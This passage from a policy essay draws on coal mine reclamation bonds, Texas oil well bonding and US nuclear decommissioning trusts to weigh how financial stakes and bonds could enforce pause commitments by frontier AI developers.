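- **Self-bonds.** The company promises to pay from its own funds.
- **State pools.** Companies usually post less than the full cost and pay a fee on each ton of coal into a shared fund, which helps to restore the mines of members that default.

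Regulators held about $10.2 billion in coal mine reclamation bonds in 2017, which appears to be the latest national total. Surety bonds made up 76% of it, and collateral and self-bonds made up 12% each. Sureties sometimes fail too. One that had guaranteed $760,000 of reclamation work in Alabama became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected only $127,000.

Pools have a different weakness, because several members can fail in the same downturn. *Reclaiming Coal Mines*, a paper by the campaign group Virginia Conservation Network, argues that Virginia's pool and self-bonds leave the state unable to pay for restoration if companies default, which weakens the state's threats against them. A pool of frontier AI developers would have very few members to share a loss.

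Companies forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. GAO found that the money covered the required work in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, while regulators had not yet determined the cost in the other 26%. So the bond was enough in about 70% of the cases with a known outcome. These figures exclude the pools. GAO didn't ask how large the shortfalls were, so a gap of $10,000 counts the same as one of $10 million.

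Water pollution is one cause of shortfalls. Regulators cannot approve a mine that they expect to pollute water for many years, so the original bond doesn't cover such pollution. If it appears late in the mine's life, the company may be unable to add to the bond. Sureties also dislike duties with no end date, and Pennsylvania lets companies set up trust funds for water treatment instead. An AI developer bound by a pause covenant might likewise be unable to increase its stake if it had to do so only after a test revealed more danger than expected.

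### Self-bonding and the bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016

To qualify for self-bonding, a company needs a record of solvency and either a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States.

The federal Office of Surface Mining approved the self-bonding rules in 1983, when it thought some coal companies were sound enough that bankruptcy was unlikely. It also wanted rules that regulators could apply without hiring financial experts. But company accounts cover only past finances, and a healthy subsidiary could qualify while its parent was in trouble. A state also might not know how much a company had self-bonded elsewhere.

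Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the country's largest coal companies, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. They had about $2 billion in self-bonds, most of it in Wyoming. Brown (2016), American Bankruptcy Institute, Insurance Journal (2016) and Wyoming Public Media's *Peabody Reaches Deal With Regulators On Outstanding Reclamation Obligations* (2016) reported what the companies owed there and what the state secured during the bankruptcies:

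| Company | Self-bonded in Wyoming | Secured by the state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch | $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | More than $700 million | $127 million | At most 18% |

In May 2015, Wyoming found that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to post other security. Alpha sued, and a judge postponed the case so that the two sides could negotiate. Alpha filed for bankruptcy four days later.

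Federal rules required Alpha to replace its self-bonds or stop mining and restore the land. But closing the mines would have ended the income that was supposed to pay for the restoration. Peabody later argued in bankruptcy court that it could not keep its mines open if it had to secure the full amount.

Wyoming therefore let Alpha continue mining without valid security. In return, the state got a claim to $61 million ahead of Alpha's other creditors, while its claim to the remaining $350 million ranked behind other debts, according to Wyoming Public Media's *WY & Alpha Reach Agreement On Clean-Up Debt* (2015). Brown reported that officials said the public had not paid a dollar for Alpha's Wyoming mines and no miner had lost a job. The chairman of a local landowners' group complained that the state had accepted 15 cents on the dollar. Wyoming's main mistake was accepting the self-bonds years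 earlier, which left it with few good choices by the time of the agreement.

The outcome was better than these settlements suggest. Alpha's lenders created a company, Contura, to buy the Wyoming mines, and Contura needed Alpha's federal mining leases. The Casper Star Tribune reported in *Contura acquires Wyoming assets after Alphas bankruptcy emergence* that the Interior Department threatened to block the transfer unless someone replaced the self-bonds. Contura agreed to provide surety or collateral bonds for the whole $411 million, according to *Self-bonds booted in Alpha bankruptcy agreement* by WORC, a campaign group that welcomed the deal.

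In 2017 Peabody also gave up self-bonding and arranged $1.26 billion in third-party bonds, the American Bankruptcy Institute noted. A year earlier it had said it couldn't fully secure its reclamation obligations in Wyoming and three other states, but by 2017 it was about to leave bankruptcy with less debt. Cloud Peak Energy, which had not gone bankrupt, dropped self-bonding voluntarily, according to the Sightline Institute (2017).

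The Interior Department succeeded with Alpha because it controlled something the new owner needed. A government that wants a stake from an AI developer would have the most leverage before it signs a contract or grants a permit for a data centre. After that, it has to threaten to take the contract or permit away, and may find, as Wyoming did, that carrying out the threat would hurt its own interests.

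Regulators can also weaken a bond by lowering the cost estimate used to set its amount. In the months before the court approved Alpha's bankruptcy plan, Wyoming adopted policies to reduce estimated bonding costs, according to the Wyoming Mining Association's *Bankruptcy court approves Alpha Natural Resources bankruptcy plan ends self bonding*.

### What survives a bankruptcy

In *Bankruptcy as Bailout*, Macey and Salovaara (2019) calculated from company filings that four of the largest coal companies shed almost $5.2 billion in environmental and retiree liabilities between 2012 and 2017. They explain that bankruptcy courts generally treat a regulatory duty to pay money like an ordinary contract debt, while injunctions effectively come ahead of other claims.

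The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985). A court had ordered William Kovacs to clean up a hazardous waste site and not to bring more waste there. When he failed to clean it up, the state took over the site and asked him for money. The Supreme Court held that his duty to clean up had become a debt, which bankruptcy could cancel, but it did not extend that ruling to the ban on bringing more waste.

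A pause resembles a ban on adding more waste. If a bankrupt developer owed $1 billion for breaking a pause, the beneficiary would probably have to share what was left with other creditors. A court order forbidding the developer to train would have a better chance of surviving the bankruptcy. A surety would also still owe the money it had guaranteed.

Coal companies also transferred their obligations to weaker companies. In 2007 Peabody spun off Patriot Coal with 13% of its coal reserves, 40% of its healthcare obligations and $233 million in cleanup costs. Arch then transferred 12% of its assets and 97% of its retiree and healthcare liabilities. Patriot went bankrupt in 2012 and 2015, which wiped out these obligations. During its own bankruptcy, Peabody moved hundreds of millions of dollars in environmental obligations to a subsidiary called Gold Fields, which had about $6 million in assets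 to meet claims of almost $13 billion.

Macey and Salovaara conclude that giving regulatory claims priority doesn't help if the company has no assets left. An AI developer could escape its pause covenant by leaving it with the old company and moving its chips, models and researchers to a new one that hadn't signed it. The covenant should therefore bind affiliates, and require anyone who takes over the models or computing power to accept the duty to pause and replace the stake.

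### The rules since 2016

The bankruptcies changed company practice more than federal law. In August 2016 the federal office advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds until the coal market recovered, and the next month it announced plans to revise its rules. It withdrew the advice after a change of administration. In October 2017 the Interior Department said it was reconsidering whether to revise the rules.

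The Bureau of Land Management ended self-bonding for metals and other hardrock minerals in 2001, also after bankruptcies. In 2018 GAO asked Congress to abolish self-bonding for coal, the only kind of mining or energy production it had reviewed where federal rules still allowed the practice. Congress had not done so as of February 2026, according to GAO. Some states have acted without Congress. Virginia, for example, no longer accepts self-bonds, although it still held about $25 million of old ones in 2017.

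Federal oversight has weakened. The federal office's staff fell from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Coal Mine Reclamation*. In February 2026 the office repealed a Biden administration revision of its rules on "ten-day notices", the warnings it sends to states about possible violations, and restored the 2020 version, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026).

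More than half of the country's roughly 5,000 coal permits have had no production since 2000, and GAO found that companies had not restored hundreds of these sites. The federal office doesn't measure how long restoration takes. Ward (2026), in *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned*, reported that GAO also criticised the office for not setting clear standards for when cleanup must happen.

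These idle mines show that a bond can secure the cost of an obligation without ensuring that the company meets it on time. A company can put off the work for years if the regulator is unwilling to declare a default. Such a delay would completely defeat a pause, so a pause covenant needs a start date that takes effect without agency action.

### Why a pause bond can only punish

Suppose a mine would cost the company $7 million to restore, or $8 million if the regulator hired a contractor. The regulator holds $8 million of the company's cash as a bond. If the company abandons the site, it saves $7 million and loses $8 million, so it has a reason to do the work. If it defaults anyway, perhaps because it has run out of money, the regulator can use the bond to hire a contractor, who can still restore the land even if the work happens three years late.

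The cost of the neglected reclamation work is a natural amount for the bond because it is enough to pay a contractor and roughly matches what the company would save by walking away. Federal rules limit the bond to paying for restoration by requiring the regulator to return any surplus it collects.

A forfeited mining bond can still pay for someone else to reclaim the land, but nobody else can perform a pause for the developer, so a forfeited pause bond means that the pause has failed. For the same reason, a rule that limited the forfeiture to the cost of finishing the work would give no figure for a pause bond. The stake can only deter the developer beforehand and punish it afterwards, and courts often refuse to enforce penalties unless a statute authorises them.

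The contrast is weaker for mining damage that money can't fully repair, such as a stream that stays polluted for decades, but even then the regulator can pay to run a treatment plant.

One reply is that forfeited money could pay for defensive or safety work. If a developer trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the money could fund protective equipment, faster vaccine production and better screening of DNA orders. The public would be safer than if the money went to a rival, and the payment would look more like compensation.

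Coal regulation offers a small precedent for using penalties to pay for repairs. Between 2012 and 2017, the federal mining office set aside about $2.8 million in civil penalties to help states restore mines where the bonds had fallen short. But the amount depended on how many companies were caught breaking the rules, and it was tiny compared with the $10.2 billion in bonds.

The reply works best where defenders can fix a specific harm. Suppose a model trained during a pause could exploit 5,000 software flaws, and each cost $20,000 to fix. A stake of $100 million would pay for all the repairs, just as a reclamation bond pays to restore a mine site. But if the developer earned $300 million by breaking the pause, it would still gain $200 million after forfeiting the stake. The parties could raise the stake to $400 million to deter this, but the cost of repair would not justify the extra $300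 million.

The protective work could also come too late, because attackers could use the flaws as soon as they had access to the model, while repairs might take months and new vaccines years. If the work is worth $100 million, it is better to fund it before anyone breaks a pause than to wait for a forfeited bond to pay for it. No known defence would make up for losing control of a very capable model, so no contractor could quote a price for one.

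A developer might also claim that the payment made up for the breach, much as some companies buy carbon offsets and keep polluting. Spending a forfeited stake on safety is sensible, but it doesn't make the stake a reclamation bond.

Outside contractors could perform some of the duties that accompany a pause if the developer neglected them. A laboratory could test the model, and a security company could protect its weights. Contractors could bid for this work, and a bond could cover the winning price, as it does for a mine. The promise to stop training would need a separate and probably much larger stake, based on what the developer would gain by continuing.

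## Oil well bonds in Texas and the theory of assurance bonds

A coal mine bond pays for work that a contractor can price. In the late 1980s, economists proposed a different bond for new activities whose worst effects nobody can price. The firm would post the bond in advance and get the money back as it showed that the activity was safe. The reason to require either kind of bond is that a firm can't lose more than it owns. The best evidence on how firms react to an ordinary bond comes from Texas, where a 2001 law extended bonding to every oil and gas producer. Many of the smallest producers left the industry, while the largest hardly reacted.

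### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a chemical company has $10 million in assets, and an accident at its plant would cause $100 million of harm. The chance of an accident is 2% a year, and a safety system costing $500,000 a year would cut it to 1%. The system would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the company could never pay more than its $10 million, so it ignores the other $90 million of harm, and the system saves it an average of just $100,000 a year.

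The company may also run a plant that should close. If the plant earns $1.2 million a year before safety costs and accidents, it does more harm than good, because accidents cost an average of $2 million a year without the system, and accidents and safety together cost $1.5 million with it. But the company expects to lose only $200,000 a year to accidents, so it keeps the plant open.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) worked out both effects. In its model, a firm chooses an amount of care, *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If an accident causes harm *L*, the best level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. If a firm cares only about its expected cost, must pay for every accident it causes, and has assets *y* smaller than *L*, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore takes too little care, or none if *y* is small enough.

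The problem is milder if the firm has to pay only when it was careless. Suppose the chemical company had $30 million. If it had to pay for every accident, the safety system would save it $300,000 a year, which is still less than the system costs. If installing the system freed it from liability, it would save $600,000 a year, so it would buy the system. A pause stake has the same advantage, because a developer that stops when it should forfeits nothing.

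One remedy is to make the company buy insurance for the full $100 million. Shavell shows that the result depends on whether the insurer can check that the safety system works. If it can, it can charge about $1 million a year instead of $2 million, and the company will install the system. If it can't, the company pays the same premium with or without the system and has no reason to be careful, since the insurer will cover the harm. In both cases, a plant that earns $1.2 million would close. A surety is in much the same position as an insurer when the firm it backed is bankrupt and can't repay it.

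Even the richest AI developers are judgment-proof against the worst disasters, since none could pay for damage on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic.

### Bonds for harm that nobody can price

Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, asked how a regulator should treat an activity with no precedent. He wanted to prevent surprises like thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. He distinguished between the familiar parts of an activity, whose risks a regulator can estimate from experience, and the parts that nobody has tried before. The bond reflects the average expected harm for the familiar parts and the worst believable harm for the new ones. The worst-case amount isn't reduced for the chance that the harm won't happen, because nobody knows that chance.

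For example, experience with similar products might suggest that a new pesticide has a 10% chance of causing a spill that would cost $20 million, which adds $2 million to the bond. The regulator also thinks the pesticide could plausibly destroy a $300 million fishery, but can't say how likely this is. In the simplest version of the scheme, the manufacturer would post $302 million.

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed such bonds as a general method of regulation. The money would sit in an interest-bearing escrow account, and the firm would get it back only if it proved that the suspected damage had not happened and would not happen. If damage did occur, the money would pay for repairs and compensation. This scheme would put the burden of proof on the firm, whereas regulators often have to show that a product is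 harmful before they can restrict it.

In *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, Costanza and Cornwell (1992) added a court-like body that would use independent research to settle disputes about refunds. They argue that the bond would cost firms little because they would earn interest on it. As with cash in escrow, this understates the cost to a fast-growing company.

In Perrings's original version, the authority keeps the interest and spends it on research, so the bond is more expensive and can delay a project. At an interest rate of 5%, a $302 million bond costs the pesticide maker $15.1 million a year. If the pesticide would earn $10 million a year after all other costs, the firm could afford a bond of at most $200 million, so it would wait. It might then pay for research showing that the pesticide could damage no more than half of the fishery. The bond would fall to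 $152 million and cost $7.6 million a year, so the firm would go ahead. It would keep spending on research as long as each extra dollar reduced the cost of the bond by more than a dollar.

A law could bring about something close to a pause, without ordering developers to stop, by requiring a frontier developer to post a bond. The bond would grow when a test found a dangerous capability and shrink when the safeguards worked. If it cost more than the developer expected to gain from further training, the developer would wait. Nobody would have to prove that the developer had broken a promise, but inspectors would still have to catch any developer that trained without posting the bond.

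The scheme depends heavily on who decides what is believable. Perrings notes that the Chernobyl disaster may not have changed the probability of a meltdown at similar plants, but it made people much more willing to believe one could happen. The size of a bond based on belief could therefore jump after an accident at another company. He also expects firms' own research to play down the harm, which is a good reason to spend the interest from the bond on public research.

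For frontier AI, the worst harm that many experts find plausible is human extinction. No developer could post a bond large enough to cover that, or even another pandemic, so the rule would act as a ban until the developer showed that such disasters were not plausible. Some supporters of a pause would welcome this, but a legislature that wanted a ban could pass one directly.

### Limits borrowed from labour economics

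Economists had already studied a similar arrangement, in which a worker deposits money with her employer and loses it if she shirks. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, used that research to identify three obstacles to environmental bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions.

Moral hazard is the temptation to behave badly when someone else suffers the consequences. An employer who holds a deposit can profit by falsely accusing the worker of shirking. An agency that keeps forfeited bonds faces the same temptation, and might refuse refunds when its budget is tight. This is another reason to send forfeited money to a neutral fund.

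Because of liquidity constraints, or shortages of cash, many honest workers can't afford a deposit and many careful firms can't afford a bond that covers the worst case. Costanza and Cornwell reply that a firm unable to cover the damage it might cause should not leave the public to pay. They suggest that small firms could pool their resources or switch to safer methods.

Their reply is too quick, because some firms can cover their expected losses but not their largest possible ones. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out firms that could easily pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again warns that such rules can keep firms with few assets out of activities they should be allowed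 to pursue. A surety could help these firms by charging a fee based on the expected loss, but only if it can estimate that loss.

The penalty doctrine is a legal obstacle to contractual bonds, and employment law also limits what employers may take from their workers. A bond that a statute requires avoids most of these difficulties.

Shogren and colleagues also considered alternatives to bonds, including efficiency wages, which are wages above the market rate. A worker paid this way has something to lose if she is fired, even though she never paid a deposit. A government could pay a developer generously for its models and renew the contract each year only if the developer had kept its commitments to pause. The developer wouldn't have to lock up any cash, but it would risk only its future profit from that contract, and the government would have to be willing to give up the models.

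### The Texas bonding rule

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it. An unplugged well can pollute groundwater, and if the owner has gone bankrupt, the state has to pay to plug it. Regulators call these abandoned wells orphan wells.

Texas had many producers that could abandon their wells. In the late 1990s, a fifth of them had annual revenue of about $27,000 or less. The state required bonds from some producers in 1991 and from all of them under a 2001 law. A $25,000 bond could cover up to ten wells, and a $250,000 bond could cover 100 or more. Most small producers bought their bonds from a surety, which charged more if a firm had weak finances or a poor safety record.

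In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the rule's effects by comparing producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied for a licence, perhaps decades earlier, so it had nothing to do with how careful or rich the firm was. Boomhower found no sign that firms with different renewal months differed in output or number of leases.

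The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry at renewal by about five percentage points. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives yearly exit rates for producers that were already active before 1997. Each year runs from March to February:

| Producers by size | 2001, before the rule | 2002, as it took effect | 2003, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
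| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Exit rates then fell below their earlier level, so the rule probably drove out some firms that would have left within a few years anyway. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that the firms that left were more likely to have poor environmental records.

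The smallest 80% of producers cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Boomhower found no measurable effect when he repeated the comparison for the three years on either side, which suggests that the bond, not licence renewal alone, caused the cut. Producers also transferred an unusual number of leases just before their bonds fell due, and most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records.

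After the rule, firms leaving the industry orphaned about three wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23%. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, shows that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones.

The evidence on exit and output is unusually strong because the timing was close to random. The environmental evidence is weaker because it comes mainly from comparing the years before and after the rule. Oil prices rose after 2003, which gave owners another reason to keep their wells, but higher prices would not easily explain why violations fell only among small drillers.

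### Large drillers and large AI developers

There are two likely reasons why large drillers didn't react. They could already afford to plug their wells, so the bond didn't expose them to any new loss. The $250,000 bond was also tiny compared with their revenue. The largest producer took in about $2.3 billion a year, or roughly the amount of the bond every hour. The study therefore doesn't show what a large company would do if it had to post a stake large enough to matter.

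Like a large driller, an AI developer can pay for modest harm, such as a leak of customer data. It could not pay for the harm from a pandemic, so in that case it is more like the owner of a single failing well. The Texas results support Shavell's theory that firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too many risks, and become more careful when they have to bear more of the cost. The results suggest that a bond could change a frontier developer's behaviour too, but only if it were large enough to matter to the developer.

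Texas also had conditions that AI lacks. Sureties could compare thousands of producers, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and no record of broken pause covenants. Inspectors can find an unplugged well because it stays in place, whereas a secret training run may leave little evidence. A developer might also be able to avoid the bond by training its models in a country that doesn't require one, while an oil producer can't move its field to another state.

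In Texas, production moved to companies with better records, but a similar shift in AI could be harmful. If a bond caused a careful developer to stop, its customers and researchers might move to a careless rival that could afford the bond or didn't have to post one.

### Orphan wells since the rule

Texas still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells, among more than 150,000 inactive ones, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the cost of plugging and cleaning them up at a record $202 million. The cost has risen because the wells are more numerous and deeper and the work has become more expensive. These figures suggest that the bonds were too small to cover cleanup. They don't contradict Boomhower, since there might have been more orphan wells without the rule.

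Owners can also sell a well before they have to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. The wells produce similar amounts in later years, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. The Texas rule moved production towards larger firms, but the ordinary trade in old wells can undo some of that benefit. The big coal companies similarly shed their obligations by moving them to weaker firms.

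The evidence across American industries is still fairly favourable to financial assurance. Boyd, an economist who reviewed the assurance rules, concluded that they significantly improve deterrence and help governments recover their costs, although many need work.

Some states are now adjusting their bonds to the risk. According to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), published by the environmental campaign group EDF, Utah now requires more security from companies with more low-producing wells or larger cleanup costs due soon. This resembles Perrings's idea of revising a bond as the danger becomes clearer. But a company in Utah has to post the most money when its wells are nearly dry and its income is falling. A frontier developer might find a growing stake easier to afford, because the models that alarm its testers may also earn it the most.

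## Decommissioning funds for nuclear power plants

The owners of American nuclear plants, unlike oil companies in Utah, start setting aside cleanup money decades in advance, while the plants are still earning revenue. When a plant closes, its owner must decommission it, which means dismantling the reactor and reducing the remaining radioactivity until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can end the plant's licence.

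At the end of 2024, trust funds for the 94 operating US reactors held about $84 billion for decommissioning, according to the NRC staff paper *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (Kock, 2026). The funds show that companies can put very large sums beyond their own reach, and an AI developer could build up a stake from its revenue in much the same way. They are much weaker evidence that the threat of losing the money would change a company's behaviour, because a nuclear owner doesn't forfeit its fund for misconduct.

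### The minimum amount

The formula for the smallest acceptable sum is in the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*. It starts with a cost in 1986 dollars. For a pressurised-water reactor, the more common of the two American types, this is $75 million plus $8,800 for each megawatt of heat the reactor can produce, up to a maximum of $105 million. The owner multiplies that cost by

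*0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B*

where *L*, *E* and *B* are the current costs of labour, energy and waste burial, each divided by its 1986 level.

In *Report on Waste Burial Charges*, Short and Toyooka calculate the minimum decommissioning fund for a large reactor in Texas. Labour there costs 3.2 times what it did in 1986, energy 3.373 times and waste burial 6.65 times. Weighted and added together, these increases give a multiplier of 2.08 + 0.44 + 1.46, or about 3.98, and a minimum of $418 million. The same reactor on the Atlantic coast might need $585 million, mostly because burying its waste costs more.

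An owner can use its own estimate only if it is higher than the formula amount. This prevents the kind of bargaining that let Wyoming reduce its estimates for coal mines. A pause covenant could similarly tie the minimum stake to a published figure, such as the developer's revenue.

The formula is cruder than a site-specific estimate. In 2022, the NRC put the usual decommissioning cost at $300 million to $400 million per reactor, but at the end of 2024 the owners of San Onofre in California still expected to spend about $1.2 billion on one closed reactor and $1.5 billion on another.

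It also leaves out spent fuel and most buildings that never became radioactive. *Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts*, a study by the investment consultancy Callan, assumes that the work the NRC requires makes up 60% to 70% of the total cost. On that assumption, the Texas owner would need roughly $600 million to $700 million altogether.

### How owners provide the money

The NRC accepts several methods, and owners can combine them:

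- **Prepayment.** The owner deposits the full sum before the plant starts operating.
- **External sinking fund.** The owner pays into a separate account at intervals while the plant runs. It can rely on this method alone only if regulated electricity prices, or a charge that customers can't avoid, will cover the cost.
- **Surety bond, letter of credit or insurance.** The issuer guarantees the money and must pay it into a trust.
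- **Guarantee.** A parent company that passes a financial test promises to pay. An owner with no majority parent can sometimes guarantee its own costs, which comes close to self-bonding.
- **Customer contracts.** Electricity buyers promise to pay for decommissioning even if the reactor isn't running.

Owners can usually count investment growth of up to 2% a year above inflation toward the minimum. If the Texas reactor had 20 years left to run, a prepaid fund of $281 million would be enough, because at that rate it would grow to $418 million in today's money.

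The NRC's terms for sureties would be useful in a pause bond, because the surety might want to leave just before a pause. A surety that doesn't want to renew must give at least 90 days' notice. If the owner can't find an acceptable replacement within 30 days of receiving the notice, the surety must pay the full amount into the trust before the bond expires, and no one has to prove that the owner defaulted.

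### Keeping the money out of the owner's hands

In the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies whose prices weren't regulated began to buy reactors. The NRC (2002) then wrote terms for the trusts into its regulations. The money must stay in the United States, in an account that the owner and its affiliates don't administer. The trustee must be a government agency or an institution, such as a bank, with a trust business supervised by a government agency.

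Owners without regulated prices also can't manage the fund's investments from day to day, except by tracking a market index. The trustee can't buy shares in the owner or other nuclear companies, although it can hold a small amount through broad funds. Without this restriction, an accident at one plant could reduce the value of every trust just as owners needed the money.

Shares in escrow would break this rule, but that matters less for a pause. A nuclear trust has to hold its value because it must pay contractors, whereas a founder who forfeits shares still loses whatever they are worth.

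Before decommissioning starts, anyone who wants to withdraw money for more than routine expenses must give the NRC 30 working days' written notice. The trustee can't pay if the NRC objects. The money can go only towards decommissioning or into another approved form of security. Owners without regulated prices must give the same notice before they materially change the trust's terms. Anthropic's safety policy has no such notice period.

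After a plant closes, the owner gets access to the money in stages. It can spend 3% of the formula amount on planning and another 20% once it has filed its plans and waited 90 days. It must submit a cost estimate for the site before it can spend the rest.

Owners of operating reactors report to the NRC at least every two years on how much they have saved and how much they still need. Reports are due every year if the plant has closed, is within five years of closing, or is involved in a merger. NRC staff independently analyze each report. If there is a shortfall, the owner of an operating plant must correct it by the time the next report is due, while the owner of a closed plant must include extra financial security to cover it in the same report.

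### How the funds have performed

NRC staff found in the 2025 reports no shortfalls at the 94 operating reactors. The 23 closed reactors had about $11.5 billion between them, and Kock reports that all their owners showed either enough money or additional security.

Those results depend partly on future investment returns. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2* gives the balance and remaining cost for each closed reactor, and six had less money than their remaining work was expected to cost. The largest gap was at Three Mile Island's Unit 1, which had $633 million for $892 million of work. The fund had time to grow because the owner didn't plan to finish until 2081. At 2% a year above inflation, it would cover the cost after about 17 years if nobody spent any of it. Fermi 1, a small reactor in Michigan, had $3.1 million for $27.5 million of work, but its parent company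 had guaranteed $35 million.

Decommissioning funds that rely on investment returns can fall short when markets fall. In June 2009, after the financial crisis, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up apparent shortfalls. Some gave parent guarantees or added money, while others planned to leave their reactors standing for longer after closure so that the funds could recover. An AI developer couldn't delay in this way, because its duty to pause would begin as soon as a test triggered it. A pause fund should therefore hold safer assets, even though they earn less.

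A decommissioning fund is more likely to fall short when a plant closes early. Entergy shut its Vermont Yankee plant at the end of 2014, more than 17 years before the licence expired. The trust had about $665 million, while the full cost of decommissioning, storing spent fuel and restoring the site was about $1.24 billion. Entergy planned to let the fund grow and finish the work in the 2070s.

In 2019 Entergy sold the plant to NorthStar, a specialist demolition company that promised to finish by 2030. At the end of 2024, the trust still had $113.8 million for an estimated $71.6 million of remaining radiological work. The trust had enough for that part of the job mainly because NorthStar expected to do the work for much less than Entergy had estimated.

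The NRC had also allowed Entergy to spend trust money on storing spent fuel, over Vermont's objections. It has granted similar exemptions to other closed plants, including Pilgrim, Oyster Creek and Indian Point. Owners reasonably argue that somebody has to pay for guarding the fuel, because the federal government promised to start taking it in 1998 but still has nowhere to put it.

Owners can sue the government for these costs, but federal rules generally don't require them to put the damages back into the trust. In a 2021 settlement over Indian Point, New York required the new owner, Holtec, to return half of what it recovered. An independent trustee can't protect a fund if the regulator lets the owner spend it on something else.

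Holtec and NorthStar now own several closed plants. When they buy one, they usually take over its trust and the duty to decommission it. They profit by finishing the work for less than the fund contains, which gives them a reason to work quickly but also to cut corners. If the fund runs out, the subsidiary that holds the licence may have few other assets. This resembles the coal companies' transfers to weak subsidiaries, except that the money moves with the duty and the NRC must approve the new owner.

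In March 2025, GE's nuclear business transferred two closed reactors at Vallecitos in California to NorthStar. GE had secured the reactors' decommissioning, about $24 million of work, with surety bonds. It got the bonds back once cash in a trust at BNY Mellon had replaced them. When a developer sells its models or data centres, a pause covenant could likewise require the buyer's stake to be in place before the seller gets its own back.

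### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan, returned to operating status on 25 August 2025. Holtec had bought it in 2022 to dismantle it, then decided to restart it with help from a federal loan. The plant's decommissioning trust had $568.9 million at the end of 2024, but Holtec couldn't use that money for the restart because the rules reserve it for decommissioning.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting applicants for some new types of reactor provide less decommissioning funding than the formula requires. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that applicants could instead use a cost estimate for their particular design. The change is part of *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rewrite of the NRC's reactor rules that followed an executive order from President Trump.

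The current formula sets a disproportionately high minimum for small reactors, because it counts any pressurised-water reactor below 1,200 megawatts of heat as if it produced 1,200. At Texas prices, a 150-megawatt reactor would need about $341 million, or 81% of the minimum for a reactor more than 20 times as powerful. But an owner's estimate for a design that nobody has built would be hard to check, because no reactor of that design has been dismantled. Estimates for the first AI pause stakes would be hard to check for the same reason, since there would be no earlier case to compare them with.

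Eleven states objected to the proposal as a whole. *Comments of the Attorneys General of Illinois, California, New Mexico, Washington, Colorado* (Attorneys General of Illinois, California and other states, 2026) criticized the short comment period and letting companies build more of a plant before the NRC reviews it. The proposal was not yet final on 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major reactor change the NRC had completed under the order.

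The NRC's new licensing framework, adopted in 2026, keeps the duty to report on decommissioning funds and requires a report at least every two years, according to *Reporting and recordkeeping requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. In September the agency also proposed making it easier to extend decommissioning deadlines without an exemption, according to ANS's *NRC proposes rule for decommissioning timelines, groundwater protection*. An extension would give a fund more time to grow, but the public would also rely on the fund for longer.

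### Britain's shortfall

Britain also set up a separate fund but put too little into it. When the government privatised British Energy in 1996, the company's decommissioning fund started with £228 million, and the company added less than £20 million a year. British Energy nearly collapsed in 2002 after electricity prices fell. The government rescued it and promised to cover any future shortfall in what became the Nuclear Liabilities Fund.

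The estimated cost of decommissioning the company's plants then roughly doubled, reaching £23.5 billion by 2021. Most of the fund was in government accounts that paid little interest. The British government agreed to add £10.7 billion of taxpayers' money in 2020 and 2021 to make up the difference. An outside fund therefore protects the public only if someone makes the owner contribute more when costs rise.

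### Why the American trusts outlasted self-bonds

The coal companies that self-bonded promised to find the money later, then went bankrupt. Nuclear owners set money aside while their plants were profitable, and creditors couldn't easily reach it. PG&E, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, went bankrupt in 2001 and 2019, and the plant's decommissioning trusts survived both bankruptcies.

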